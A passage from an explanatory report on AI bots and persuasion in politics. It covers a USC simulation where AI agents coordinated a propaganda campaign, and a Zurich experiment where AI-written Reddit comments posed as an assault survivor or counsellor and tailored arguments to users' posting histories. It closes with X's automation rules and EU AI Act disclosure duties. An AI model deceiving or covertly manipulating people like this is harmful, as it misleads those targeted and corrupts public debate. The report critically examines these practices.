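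The networks found so far had few followers and drew few reactions, which is the main evidence against an alarming reading. Linvill has also pointed out that bots are a small share of the accounts that post about politics. But the accounts in the Clemson network never answered back, and those in Alethea's contradicted each other, so neither network was the kind of swarm that Schroeder and colleagues describe. Their failure to attract attention is weak evidence of how a better-coordinated network would do. Linvill expects operators to improve, according to Adnkronos' *Report, 'X invaded for months by army of pro-Republican bots'* (2024).

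Coordination seems at least technically possible. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) describes a simulated version of X in which ten AI agents promoted an invented candidate to 40 others. In some versions the ten knew only the goal, while in others they also knew their teammates or held strategy sessions. The researchers found similar results with 500 agents. But the audience was also made up of AI agents, so the experiment shows that agents can organise a campaign, not whether people would believe it.

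### The Zurich experiment

Researchers from the University of Zurich tried to measure persuasion among real people by deceiving them. From November 2024 to March 2025, they posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people present an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to The Decoder, they posted 1,783 comments. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The AI program also tailored its arguments to what people had written elsewhere on Reddit.

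The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment had ended. They argued that its benefits outweighed the risks because society needs to understand covert AI persuasion to defend against it. They also said a person had checked every comment for harmful content before it was posted. The argument for experimenting on a real forum has some merit, since people in a laboratory know they are in a study and may be more suspicious than people on a forum.

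The moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation". Nobody had consented, and the forum's rules prohibit undisclosed AI. OpenAI had earlier studied persuasion with an offline archive of the same forum, which the moderators considered an acceptable alternative. An archive can't show whether an argument changes the mind of the person it addresses, but a study could if it used volunteers who agreed in advance to debate either people or programs.

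The false identities were also a scientific weakness. If an account posing as an assault survivor changes someone's mind about sexual violence, the cause may be the argument or the invented experience. Even a strong result would have limited relevance to X, where few people ask strangers to change their minds.

Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that the researchers wrote in a draft that users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments. Some users may have been suspicious without saying so. Reddit's spam filters hid 21 of the 34 accounts, though possibly because of the accounts' behaviour rather than their text.

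The university told 404 Media that its ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that the committee's advice was not binding. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university gave the principal investigator a warning but defended its approval of the study. The researchers then decided not to publish their results, so other scientists cannot properly assess the benefit that was supposed to justify the deception.

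### Disclosure rules in late 2026

X's automation rules, inherited from Twitter, apply to programs whether or not they use AI. An automated account may reply only to people who have asked for or clearly expect the contact, and its operator can add a label naming the human-run account behind it. Both reply networks would have broken these rules even if everything they posted had been true. The rules also prohibit automated likes, with no exception for an audit like that of Morosini and colleagues.

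In the EU, the transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of AI systems designed to interact directly with people must ensure that those people know they are dealing with AI, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. Providers must also mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule, according to CMS's *EU AI Act transparency real world examples*.

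Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must also disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. It is unclear whether a one-line reply praising a candidate counts as informing the public. The Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, so ethics committees might still set the main limits on an experiment like the one in Zurich.

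Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and national authorities handle most of the enforcement. They must identify a company before they can fine it for selling an undisclosed chatbot, and the operators of the Clemson and Alethea networks remain unidentified.
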